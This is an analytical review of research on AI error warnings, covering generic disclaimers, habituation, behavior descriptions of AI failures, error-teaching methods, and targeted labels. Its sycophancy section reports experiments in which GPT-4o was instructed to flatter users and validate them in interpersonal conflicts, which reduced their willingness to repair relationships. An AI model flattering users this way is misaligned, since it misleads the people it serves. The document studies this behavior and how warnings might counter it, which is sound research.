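A warning can inform only people who don't already know its content. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income. Among respondents, 70% thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% thought it rarely does, and 2% thought it never does. Users and non-users gave similar answers.

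The survey's authors work for Google and for the Ad Council Research Institute, part of an American nonprofit that produces public-service advertising. Google makes Gemini, so it has an interest in what the survey recommends about warnings.

Respondents read sample statements and highlighted words they liked or found helpful in one color, and words they disliked or found unhelpful in another. In one statement, "AI can make mistakes" received about 1.5 positive marks for every negative one, while the instruction that followed it, "Verify the results", received four. Both phrases received more positive marks than negative, but respondents clearly preferred the instruction. Kelley and colleagues conclude that companies should avoid "vague, repeated warnings" and give clear advice on how to check results.

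We can't tell from the survey whether "Verify the results" leads to more checking than "AI can make mistakes", or whether either helps anyone find an error, because nobody in it used an AI answer to make a decision. Respondents said which phrases they liked, which isn't evidence that those phrases change behavior. They also liked phrases such as "constantly improving" and "getting more accurate", which could easily make people check less.

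Their comments are more informative about why a general warning might fail. Of 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking AI output, 75% reported doing it at least sometimes. The true share is probably lower, because people tend to describe themselves as careful. Some checked only when a result looked suspicious, which misses errors that look plausible. Others thought checking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

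Several respondents wanted details that the warning leaves out. One asked, "What categories are more reliable? What % of errors are found?" Others asked how the company expected them to double-check.

### Repetition

Even a warning that people read the first time may lose its effect through habituation, a decline in response to something encountered repeatedly. Computer security researchers have studied habituation to pop-ups about unsafe websites and files. *Safety Nudges* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that users pay less and less attention to repeated warnings and follow them less often. Anderson, Vance and colleagues titled their article on this change "From Warning to Wallpaper" (cited in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026).

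There is good reason to expect the same with chatbots, because the warning appears under right and wrong answers alike. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong. Someone who reads 100 answers sees 100 warnings, five of them under wrong answers. If the reader notices two of the errors, the other 98 warnings will seem unnecessary.

Nobody appears to have measured habituation to the fixed warning on a chatbot's screen. *Safety Nudges* comes closest. In its field study, people used ChatGPT or Claude with a browser extension that displayed alerts about risks. But those alerts depended on the conversation, and the researchers say differences between weeks could reflect changes in people's tasks or their awareness of the study's subject. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an experiment on where to place disclaimers, mentions habituation only as a possibility.

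The findings from security may not transfer directly to chatbot warnings. A security pop-up usually interrupts people and makes them click, so they have to learn to ignore it, whereas they can ignore small print under a text box from the first day. A more prominent chatbot warning might attract attention, at least for a while, but it would be more annoying. In the pilot for *The Transparency Trap*, the researchers removed a red-bordered box from the top of the page because it was too distracting.

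Habituation also differs from learning that the AI is usually right. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents used to check results, but had "become more trusting" after using AI for a long time. That person may still notice the warning but disagree with it. Changing the warning's color or position could help with habituation, but would not help someone whose experience contradicts the message.

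Most experiments on general warnings last less than an hour, so they can't detect either change. A proper test would follow new users for several months, insert known errors at intervals, and record whether people looked at the warning and whether they caught the errors.

### Advertising against the warning

Companies also have a commercial reason to make people expect good answers. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher, who says removing medical disclaimers may be one way to win trust in a competitive market. He says removing them makes people worry less about false medical advice and increases use. This is an outside researcher's guess about motives, and the count of disclaimers does not show why disclaimers became less common.

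A simple model shows how advertising can weaken a warning. Checking an answer is worthwhile when:

chance of an error × cost of acting on it > cost of checking

Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes and finds any error, while a missed error wastes 20 minutes. People should then check whenever they think the chance of an error is above 10%. If advertising persuades a user that the chance is 5% when it is really 15%, that user will stop checking. "AI can make mistakes" won't change this decision, because it is just as true at 5% as at 15%. Instructions on how to check quickly could help, because a faster check is worth doing even when an error seems less likely.

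The experiments with the dating model support the first step, since people who read a high accuracy figure followed the AI more often before seeing any results. But those experiments used a percentage, which is less vague than an advertisement, and did not include a warning.

A single sentence can contain both a promise and a warning. One sample statement in Kelley and colleagues' survey reads that getting answers "can be even easier with AI, but AI can make mistakes". OpenAI's terms likewise state that it is constantly working to make its services more accurate and reliable, just before telling users not to rely on the output alone. The promise and the warning can both be true of an improving product, but users have to decide how much weight to give each. In *Walters*, OpenAI benefited from the view that a reasonable user would verify a claim before believing it, which a company would be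 unlikely to say in an advertisement.

### The case for keeping the line

General warnings are still defensible because they take up one line, need no test data, and apply to any question a user might ask. They may also inform the roughly one in five survey respondents who thought generative AI rarely or never errs. Kelley and colleagues themselves say new users may need reminders more often than experienced ones.

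Another argument for general warnings doesn't depend on whether they change behavior. If a company knows that its product sometimes produces false statements, users have a right to hear that from the company. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, almost everyone who saw no AI label still knew that they had talked to a chatbot, but few people would conclude that the company could therefore hide that fact. Honesty is a good reason to put the warning somewhere visible, but it doesn't require repeating it under every answer.

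The low cost to the company is a weaker argument for posting a warning, because the warning may harm readers. Some may reject good advice, and others may take the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the product more. Microsoft's *Google Gemini* presents Gemini's disclaimer as an example of making clear how well a system works, but adds that measures against overreliance "can backfire" and need testing with actual users.

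A company could show new users the general warning and later use the same space for a more specific one. For example, OpenAI's family guide already advises users to be more careful with ambiguous questions, very specific details and recent events. Users could at least compare that advice with the question they had just asked.

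## Descriptions of the kinds of case an AI gets wrong

From a behavior description, users can learn both what kind of case an AI gets wrong and how often. The cases can share any feature that users would understand, such as low exposure in a photograph, and the description doesn't have to include a percentage. Cabrera and colleagues, who introduced the term "behavior description", suggest this one for image-captioning software: "our system often describes mountain climbing as skiing". OpenAI's advice to be careful with questions about recent events identifies a kind of case, but not how often the chatbot gets such questions wrong.

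### Three design principles

Cabrera and colleagues drew three principles from earlier research:

- **Actionable.** The description should help users decide whether to override the AI and, if so, what to answer instead.
- **Simple.** It should be short and easy to remember.
- **Significant.** Developers should describe only failures that are common or have serious consequences, because people who see too many alerts start to ignore them.

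Part of the case for simplicity comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), in which online workers inspected objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting right advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and got nothing for overriding Marvin, so accepting paid only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Nobody told the workers in which cases Marvin failed, so they had to work it out from their losses.

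In one version of the experiment, an AI called Marvin was wrong about small circles. One worker learned to override it on small red circles but lost money on small blue ones, and made most of their mistakes in the first 45 or so rounds, before realizing that color didn't matter. Telling that worker in writing that Marvin was wrong about small circles would have saved them a good deal of money. Workers earned more when one rule covered all of Marvin's errors (such as red squares) than when there were two (red squares and small circles). The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as probable spam, which may also have removed people who found the task hard.

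### Why not just fix the failure?

Telling users that an AI fails on woodpeckers lets them work with the flawed system until developers can fix it. Cabrera and colleagues say fixes can be difficult because modern AI systems have no faulty line of code to correct. They cite interviews in which practitioners fixed one problem and saw the model start failing in unrelated ways, and another study in which practitioners limited updates for fear of this. A fix may also require training data that is expensive or hard to find, such as recordings of accents from around the world.

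Descriptions can also help after an AI has been fixed. Users who have learned to distrust it on woodpeckers will keep overriding it unless somebody tells them it has improved. But an out-of-date description can mislead users. If an update raised the AI's accuracy on a two-option question from 20% to 90%, users who kept reversing its answers because of the old description would be right only 10% of the time.

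### Three tasks and a simulated AI

Cabrera and colleagues tested descriptions of AI behavior on 225 American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker did one of three tasks with no AI, with an AI's answers, or with an AI's answers and the descriptions, so there were nine groups of 25. The researchers excluded 16 people who failed an attention check or scored below 10%, which left about 23 in each group.

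Each participant labeled 30 cases, with 20 from the whole dataset and five from each of two groups on which the AI did badly. In the condition with descriptions, a sentence about the AI's record appeared beside only the ten cases from those two groups.

| Task | Possible answers | AI 40% accurate | AI 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Truthful or deceptive | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
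| Satellite images | Ten kinds of scene | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Ten species | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The AI was a simulation with a fixed number of errors, so every participant saw it get 95% of the ordinary cases right and saw the lower accuracy listed in the table for the weak groups. The researchers chose the weak groups to resemble real ones. For example, the satellite groups came from pairs of scenes that image classifiers had often confused in earlier research.

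Participants were told the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the cases they saw. The researchers accepted this mismatch because making the 90% figure true with the same ten weak cases would have taken about 130 cases per person. They argue that the false figure shouldn't affect their comparisons because both AI conditions used it. This is mostly fair, but the descriptions gave one group an explanation for the errors they noticed, while the other group only saw an AI fall short of its stated accuracy. That could have made the AI without descriptions look worse than it would have with an accurate label.

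### Overall accuracy

When labeling hotel reviews, people who had the AI and the descriptions were about 14 percentage points more accurate than people who worked alone (95% interval 6 to 22). In the bird task, the difference was about 8 points (interval 0 to 16) and only just significant (p = .048). In the satellite task, accuracy did not differ significantly between any conditions.

These comparisons with people who worked alone measure the combined effect of the AI and the descriptions. To measure the effect of the descriptions themselves, people who had both must be compared with people who had the AI without the descriptions, and the overall difference between those groups was not significant in any task.

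The AI with descriptions significantly improved on working without the AI in two tasks, while the AI alone did not, but this doesn't show that the descriptions helped. Judging by the width of the interval, two groups in the review task had to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant. If the AI alone had added 7 points and the AI with descriptions 9, only the second result would have been significant, even though the descriptions had added just 2 points.

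The experiment could also have missed a real benefit. Reversing the AI's answer on every review that matched a description would have added about 13 points, as in the earlier 30-case example. A group would have needed roughly 60% of that gain, or 8 points, for the difference to be significant. People with descriptions averaged about 70% on the reviews, slightly less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. But in the bird task, they did better on average than either the AI or people working alone.

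In Cabrera and colleagues' study, two of the three tasks showed a gain over working without an AI, and none showed a significant overall gain over the AI alone. They write that the results "partially support" their hypothesis and that descriptions are no panacea. Their abstract mentions three domains and then reports that descriptions can increase accuracy, so a reader might wrongly conclude that descriptions helped in all three.

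### Accuracy on the described cases

The researchers expected any improvement to come from the ten described cases. They therefore also compared the conditions within each group of cases.

| Task | First weak group (AI 40% accurate) | Second weak group (AI 20% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | No significant difference |
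| Birds | No significant difference | Descriptions better than AI alone |

The one positive result, for woodpeckers, is fairly convincing. Its p-value was .002, which stays below .05 even when multiplied by six to account for the chance of a false positive among the six weak groups tested.

People who worked without any AI did better on woodpeckers than people who had the AI alone, and did not differ significantly from people who had the AI and the descriptions. The AI had led people into mistakes they could have avoided without it, and the descriptions seem to have undone that harm. This helps an employer who has already bought the AI, but an employer deciding whether to buy it would see no significant gain on woodpeckers.

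Always swapping the AI's two wren labels would have gained people only one more right answer in five, compared with three more for woodpeckers. A warning that the AI confuses two species 60% of the time also leaves people with nearly even odds of choosing the right one.

The hotel review results are harder to explain, since people could have gained by reversing the AI's answers. Judging from the reported intervals, people with descriptions scored about 20 points higher than people with no AI on the 20 ordinary reviews. Those reviews made up two-thirds of the total, so they account for nearly all of the 14-point overall difference. On the described reviews, therefore, people who had been shown the AI's poor record did about as well as people with no AI.

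This is what we would expect if people read "20% accurate" as a reason to ignore the AI and judge the review themselves. But people working alone were only 56% accurate on reviews in general, while always choosing the opposite of the AI's label would have been right for seven of the ten described reviews.

The wording may also have mattered. The sentence in the review task gave the AI's accuracy on "this type of instance" without naming the type or the better answer, while the sentences in the other two tasks suggested an alternative. A simple follow-up could test this by comparing the original sentence with "The AI is usually wrong about reviews like this, so the opposite label is probably right".

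All the negative results are uncertain because each person saw only five reviews from each weak group. If people were right about half the time, the test could detect an effect only if the descriptions led to nearly one more right answer out of five.

On the ordinary reviews, people with descriptions also scored about seven points higher than people with the AI alone. Cabrera and colleagues attribute this to greater reliance on the AI where no description appeared, but they report no significant difference between the two groups.

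### Learning and trust

People with descriptions became more accurate as they went along, by about 0.6 percentage points per case in the review task (roughly 18 points from the first case to the last) and 0.3 in the bird task (roughly 9 points). They were ahead of the other AI group from the start in the bird task, but in the review task the two groups started at about the same level and the group with descriptions pulled ahead later.

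The researchers conclude that descriptions help people learn faster, but the evidence is weak because they looked for learning effects only after the experiment. They found a significant trend only with descriptions, but they don't report testing whether the trends with and without descriptions differed. They also report that the two AI groups in the bird task improved at a similar rate. Still, the review result suggests that a 15-minute experiment could underestimate how much descriptions help someone who uses a tool every day.

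Some people worked out the AI's weaknesses without seeing any descriptions. One such participant in the bird task commented that the AI was good at identifying the main kind of bird but might get the subtype wrong. The comment was correct and more general than either description.

After the 30 cases, participants rated how helpful the AI was, how much they trusted it, and how likely they were to use it again. Cabrera and colleagues had predicted that descriptions would raise all three ratings, but found no significant difference in any task. Most participants rated the AI favorably whether or not they had read about its failures. This is mildly encouraging for a company that worries that admitting faults will drive customers away, although the participants were earning $2 for a short job and weren't choosing between competing products.

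The participants had no particular expertise in the tasks and nothing to lose from a wrong answer. A radiologist might notice the AI's failures without a description, or might respond to one more cautiously. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly, so the best available comparisons are with related studies.

### Telling operators when a tool is unreliable

Researchers had tested the same idea 20 years earlier on people who work with automated equipment. In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability* (Masalonis, 2003), air traffic controllers in a simulation used an automated tool to help them look for aircraft on conflicting paths. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when certain aircraft departed from their flight plans. One group of controllers learned about this weakness before the experiment.

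The trained controllers appropriately trusted the tool less in situations where it was weak, but their overall performance was no better. They reported more of the real conflicts but also more conflicts that didn't exist, which Masalonis calls a shift in bias. The training seems to have changed how readily they raised an alarm more than how well they told real conflicts from false ones. It apparently didn't make them suspicious of the tool in general, since they were more likely than the other controllers to report accepting its judgments without question.

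A year later, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) reported a clearer benefit in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*. People tend to miss failures in equipment that rarely fails. Participants who knew how the equipment's reliability depended on context detected significantly more of its failures, apparently because they divided their attention more efficiently. But the comparison group came from previous experiments, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed.

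Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, studied the question again with a proper but very small comparison group. Sixteen volunteers at a US Federal Aviation Administration research center, none of them experienced in managing traffic flow, rerouted flights around storms. They had four minutes for each set of five flights, while also answering messages and watching a congestion monitor. In most scenarios, a tool recommended routes.

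The tool used one of two algorithms. Algorithm X worked well for eastbound flights and Algorithm Y for westbound ones. The recommendations included the best route for four of the five flights when the algorithm suited the direction, and never when it didn't. Half of the volunteers saw three slides explaining this and kept a reference card. The others knew only that the tool's reliability varied.

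Trained volunteers chose better routes than the comparison group when they were busy (p = .010). When they had few messages and alerts, the two groups scored about the same, and the difference across all scenarios with recommendations was not significant (p = .089). Woroch and colleagues suggest that people with time to spare could compare the routes for themselves, so they didn't need to know when to trust the tool. Each group had only eight people, so the result needs repeating, but it fits the idea that a description helps most when people wouldn't otherwise catch the errors.

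The reference card also spared people from having to work out when the tool was reliable, which depended on both the algorithm and the direction of flight. This pattern is about as complicated as the harder of the two that Bansal and colleagues asked workers to discover by trial and error, and reading it off a card is much easier.

Woroch and colleagues deliberately gave volunteers no percentages, citing a laboratory study by Wiegmann in which some people agreed with an automated aid about as often as it was said to be right. For example, they would agree about 80% of the time with an aid described as 80% reliable. If there are two possible answers and they choose at random when to agree, they will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if they always agree.

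The same habit would make a behavior description less effective if people who read "20% accurate" reversed only 80% of the AI's labels on such reviews. Telling people to choose the other answer might avoid this, but no experiment here compared an instruction with a percentage.

### Rules that software finds and writes

In the experiments so far, the researchers already knew where the AI would fail, usually because they had arranged it. The developer of a real system has to find out. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this work with a method called IntegrAI, which has four steps:

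1. Record how accurate people are alone and when they choose to use the AI's answer.
2. Convert each case into a point in a mathematical space where similar cases lie close together, and search for regions where people rely on the AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should use it.
3. Ask a language model to describe each region in words. Then find cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and ask for a better version.
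4. Teach people the resulting rules in a series of short lessons.

One region in a set of driving photographs contained empty highways at night. A language model first described the region in terms of highways, night and weather, but did not mention that there were no cars. After two rounds of correction, it specified an "uncongested highway". The rule for users might then be to ignore the AI on such photographs.

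In each lesson, people judged an example and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then read the rule, saw both accuracy figures for the region, and could browse other examples from it. They repeated any lesson whose example they got wrong. The training therefore involved far more than reading a sentence beside a case.

The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style multiple-choice questions, with help from GPT-3.5-turbo. Some people saw a recommendation beside each relevant case to use or ignore the AI, either in addition to the lessons or instead of them. The table gives average accuracy.

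| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, or about one photograph in 20 (p = .042 after correction for multiple tests). It is less clear that the written rules caused this gain. Another group practiced on examples with feedback but read no descriptions, and scored 80.4%. This wasn't significantly better than the score of people who used the AI without lessons, and Mozannar and colleagues infer that the full lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. But the group given the full lessons scored only 2.2 points higher than the practice group,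 a difference that could easily be due to chance with groups of about 50.

Everyone in both tasks also read an introductory card, modeled on a model card, that gave the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on unusual subgroups. The comparison therefore measures only what lessons add to a written description. The researchers think the card may explain why people with the AI did reasonably well even without lessons, but they didn't test the card separately.

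On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. The recommendations on their own appeared to lower accuracy by about five points, though this was not significant after correction (p = .101), and people who saw them took about six seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons failed because of the wide gap between the AI's accuracy and people's own, and because the AI's explanations were convincing. The gap alone could explain the failure. Someone who gets 53% of questions right gains by overriding the AI only in subjects where the AI's accuracy is below 53%, even if the AI is relatively weak in many others.

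Some of the rules were also poor. A sample screen in the paper shows a question about which trait a child might inherit physically from his father. The AI chooses a gap in the teeth, which is clearly right because the other options are a favorite color, a sense of fun and a liking for dogs. The recommendation beside it is to ignore the AI because it is often wrong on topics "such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics". This rule is too broad to be simple, and following it here would mean rejecting a correct answer.

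### Predicting errors and correcting them

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) considered three explanations for the failure on exam questions: the model's errors might not follow patterns worth teaching, the software might describe the patterns badly, or final accuracy might be the wrong test of whether people had learned anything.

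To decide whether a pattern is worth teaching, they use two measures:

Coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the AI's errors

Error ratio = errors in the group ÷ right answers in the group

High coverage means learning one pattern prepares people for many of the errors. A high error ratio means the AI is often wrong when the pattern applies. By these measures, the simulated AI in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues was almost ideal for teaching. It made eight errors in 30 cases, and two descriptions covered seven of them. The first weak group had a coverage of 38% and an error ratio of 1.5, and the second had a coverage of 50% and a ratio of 4.

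Real models' errors fell less neatly into categories. Stringham and colleagues examined answers to 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one required. They counted a skill as worth teaching users about if the error ratio was at least 0.5, or at least one wrong answer in three. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later and better model, had only one, which covered 11.2%, so a user who memorized that skill would still have no warning of almost nine-tenths of the model's errors.

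These models are now old, and sorting the problems differently might reveal sharper patterns. The researchers also left out one skill with 0% accuracy because it would have skewed the analysis, although a skill the AI never gets right would be the easiest to teach users about. Even so, there were patterns worth teaching, so a lack of them can't explain the earlier failure.

Bad descriptions are a more likely cause. Stringham and colleagues used several methods to describe weak groups that had already been identified, then used a language model to rate how well each description matched its group, from 1 to 5. IntegrAI's descriptions never averaged above 3.25. Descriptions rated 3 often left out something important and could be misleading. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better, with averages of up to 4.5, though this also did badly on some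 sets.

They then tested whether people could predict the AI's errors. For each of 20 multiple-choice questions, 20 volunteers said whether they would use the AI, would avoid it, or were unsure. The volunteers then studied descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, taken from the earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 volunteers improved, and the average improvement was large (Cohen's *d* = 0.88, p = .0009).

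This result is promising but far from conclusive. The study had no control group that judged the questions twice without the teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from judging them a second time. The volunteers were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after a pilot with online workers produced only two usable responses out of six. People without graduate training in computer science improved more than those with it (by 20 percentage points, against 11), which suggests that the general public might benefit if people could be persuaded to read the descriptions.

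The results also varied by subject. For questions on global facts, the share of correct predictions rose from 13% to 87%, and for elementary mathematics from 60% to 92%. For moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%, and for machine learning from 50% to 8%. The descriptions named most of the subjects where predictions improved. Where predictions got worse, people seem to have applied descriptions that didn't fit the question. Cabrera and colleagues avoided this problem by having the software determine when a description applied.

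Stringham and colleagues did not measure whether the teaching led to more correct answers. The earlier exam-question experiment, which used the same descriptions with different people, found that it didn't. The two results are compatible, since a person can correctly predict that the AI will get a statistics question wrong without knowing the right answer. The researchers argue that predicting errors is therefore the better test of teaching. It is a better test of whether people understood the descriptions, but it measures only part of what matters to someone who needs the statistics answer and can't ask a statistician.

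Another option is to update the description as people work. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, recommends showing users where the AI has succeeded and failed in each domain so far, instead of relying only on a fixed summary written in advance. The study did not test this recommendation. Somebody would have to mark the AI's answers, and early records would be short. An AI that is right 20% of the time on some kind of question will get at most two of the first five right in 94% of cases, so a serious weakness would show up quickly. But an AI that is right 70% of the time will also get at most two right in 16% of cases, and its record would then discourage users from taking good advice.

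## Warnings that name a particular fault or risk

A developer may know that a chatbot flatters people or invents sources, but not how often it does so on any given kind of question. The developer then can't write most behavior descriptions, but can still name the fault in a targeted warning. Such a warning seems clearly better than "AI can make mistakes". Three experiments published in 2026 tested more specific texts of this kind for a flattering chatbot, health advice and a tool that examines photographs of skin. All three measured what people thought or intended, not whether they made better decisions.

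### Five kinds of detail

A warning can be specific in several ways. The table adds different details to a warning about an invented chatbot that makes things up.

| Kind of detail | Invented example | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| The fault | "This chatbot may invent details." | People know what sort of error to look for |
| The consequence | "People have taken the wrong dose because of an invented detail." | People have a reason to check |
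| The domain | "In answers about medicines, it may invent doses." | People know when to be careful |
| The individual case | "The dose in this answer does not match the official leaflet." | People know that this answer needs checking |
| What to do | "Compare any dose with the leaflet in the box." | People can find a better answer |

Each detail in a warning addresses a different obstacle, so comparing a short, vague warning with a long, detailed one can't show which detail made the difference.

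### Labels on a flattering chatbot

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI to agree with and flatter people even when they are wrong. To test warnings about it, Ibrahim and colleagues asked each of their 2,610 participants to recall a real dispute, such as one about excluding someone, and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone used the same version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". It also never suggested an action, such as apologizing, unless the user asked about one. The four groups differed only in the banner above the chat:

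- **No label.**
- **AI disclosure:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Sycophancy label:** "This chatbot is AI", followed by "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- **Consequence label:** the sycophancy label, plus a sentence about "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

The table shows the effect of each label compared with no label, as Cohen's *d*, with 95% intervals for the last two outcomes.

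| Outcome | AI disclosure | Sycophancy label | Consequence label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | None detected | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | None detected | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | None detected | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | None detected | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Perceived quality of its answers | None detected | None detected | −0.14 |
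| Feeling understood and cared for | None detected | None detected | None detected |
| Belief in having been right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Labeling the chatbot as sycophantic made people think slightly less of it. Adding a description of the consequence had little further effect. Perceived quality dropped detectably, but the other effects were no larger than with the label alone.

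Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The consequence label's effect on people's belief that they had been right (−0.09) was almost as large as its effect on perceived objectivity (−0.11), though only the second was statistically significant. The researchers had also decided in advance to conclude that a label made no meaningful difference only if the interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. Of the four effects in question (two specific labels on two measures of influence), only the consequence label's effect on willingness to repair the conflict met that standard.

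An earlier experiment measured the influence that a warning would have to undo. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss real conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot raised people's belief that they had been right by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 0.49 points. Judging from the reported intervals, these effects were about 0.63 and 0.26 standard deviations.

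By that measure, the specific labels probably undid about a seventh of sycophancy's effect on people's belief that they had been right, and at most about a third. Their effect on repairing the conflict is much less certain. The interval for the sycophancy label runs from making the harm slightly worse to undoing two-thirds of it.

It is also unclear which participants needed to change their minds. The disputes were real and ambiguous, and the researchers heard only one side of each. Some participants may have been right, and a label that made everyone doubt themselves a little could have misled them. The researchers measured influence with ratings made straight after the chat, so the experiment doesn't show whether anybody later apologized.

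Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through feelings, which the labels didn't affect. This fits the result that people felt just as understood and cared for with a label as without one. They also suggest that people may have thought the warning applied to others, or that the label gave them a false sense of understanding the system. The experiment didn't test any of these explanations.

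The failure of the plain AI disclosure matters for policy because recent legislative proposals on social uses of AI have focused on that kind of label. The result is also consistent with another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which 801 people read a reply that supposedly came from either a person or an AI. Sycophantic replies influenced them about equally in both cases.

### Risk cards for health advice

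The risk cards that Zhou and colleagues gave to people seeking health advice were much more detailed. Each card showed an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. In one example, a user mentions a partner and plans to start a family, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

The researchers divided their 500 participants into five groups. One saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" beneath the chatbot's answers. Each of the other four first read a different set of cards. Some cards covered the risks of language models in general, and others covered risks specific to health. Some people also read cards about the causes of these risks, such as the fact that a language model generates text from probabilities and often can't trace its sources.

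Everyone then saw the same five conversations, in which ChatGPT answered questions about prediabetes, low mood, loneliness, knee pain and healthy eating. Afterward, they rated their trust in chatbots for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use one. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*.

| Comparison | Trust | Confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
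| Any cards vs. "AI can make mistakes" | −0.45 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Health-specific vs. general risks | −0.26 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Causes explained vs. not explained | −0.21 (borderline, p = .071) | −0.06 (not significant) |

Trust fell two to four times as much as with the sycophancy labels, but the cards also required far more attention. Each stayed on the screen for at least five seconds, and people answered questions about how important the risk was and whether they had known about it. They then wrote a short reflection. The comparison group did none of this, so the detail in the cards may have mattered less than the time people spent thinking about risks.

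The comparison between health-specific and general cards is fairer, because both groups did the same exercise and both sets of cards used health conversations as examples. But the researchers took the two sets from different published lists, so the cards also named different risks. Naming the domain may have made the warning feel more relevant, or the health risks may have been more alarming.

Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as a way to correct misplaced trust. Among people who saw only the general warning, those who did worst on a two-question quiz about AI trusted chatbots most and felt most confident about when to use them. The cards brought low scorers' trust closer to that of the people who did best. That could well be an improvement, but a high score on two questions doesn't show that someone's level of trust is correct, and the researchers didn't measure whether the chatbot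 deserved more trust or less.

The confidence ratings have a similar problem. The researchers predicted that the cards would make people more confident, and they treat the lack of an increase as disappointing. But if the least knowledgeable people started out the most confident, some of them needed to become less confident.

The example conversations may have been the most useful part of the cards. One participant had thought some of the chatbot's replies were fine until they read the card's explanation of what was wrong. People can't learn to recognize an error this way from a one-line label. But some people drew the wrong lesson from the examples. One took a chatbot's mention of the user's age as a sign that it was secretly collecting data.

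### The limits of a skin-cancer tool

In a third experiment, reported in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) told people about a specific technical weakness in a single-purpose tool. The tool was an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles and similar marks. The researchers showed 418 British adults 15 predictions each. Every photograph appeared with a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score based on how closely the photograph resembled the AI's training data, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction.

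The five groups received different introductions. The limitation group saw one confident and one unconfident prediction, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output, even though the skin was the same. The table shows each group's average trust in the predictions, which combines two ratings made for every photograph.

| Introduction | Average trust (0–100) |
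|---|---|
| No example predictions | 67 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 |
| One confident and one unconfident prediction | 71 |
| The same two kinds of prediction, plus the limitation | 73 |

People who read about the limitation trusted the predictions about six points more than people who saw no examples, and estimated the AI's accuracy about six points higher. Both differences were statistically significant, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' background, such as how readily they trusted AI in general. On a longer questionnaire about trust in the whole system, the difference disappeared after the same adjustment.

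Ventura and colleagues present these results as partial support for their prediction that exposing limitations calibrates trust best, meaning that it brings trust closest to the AI's real performance. But the limitation group saw both the limitation and example predictions, while the first group saw neither. A better comparison is the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the limitation. Trust in that group was only about two points lower, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The interval runs from about three points less trust with the limitation to about seven points more.

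The limitation group scored higher on a check of what they had learned, so they evidently took in the text, but they may not have known how to use it. Although the text named a specific fault, it gave them almost nothing to look for in the photograph. People can see that a photograph is blurred, but they can't tell by looking whether a mole's rotation has misled the AI, because a mole has no right way up.

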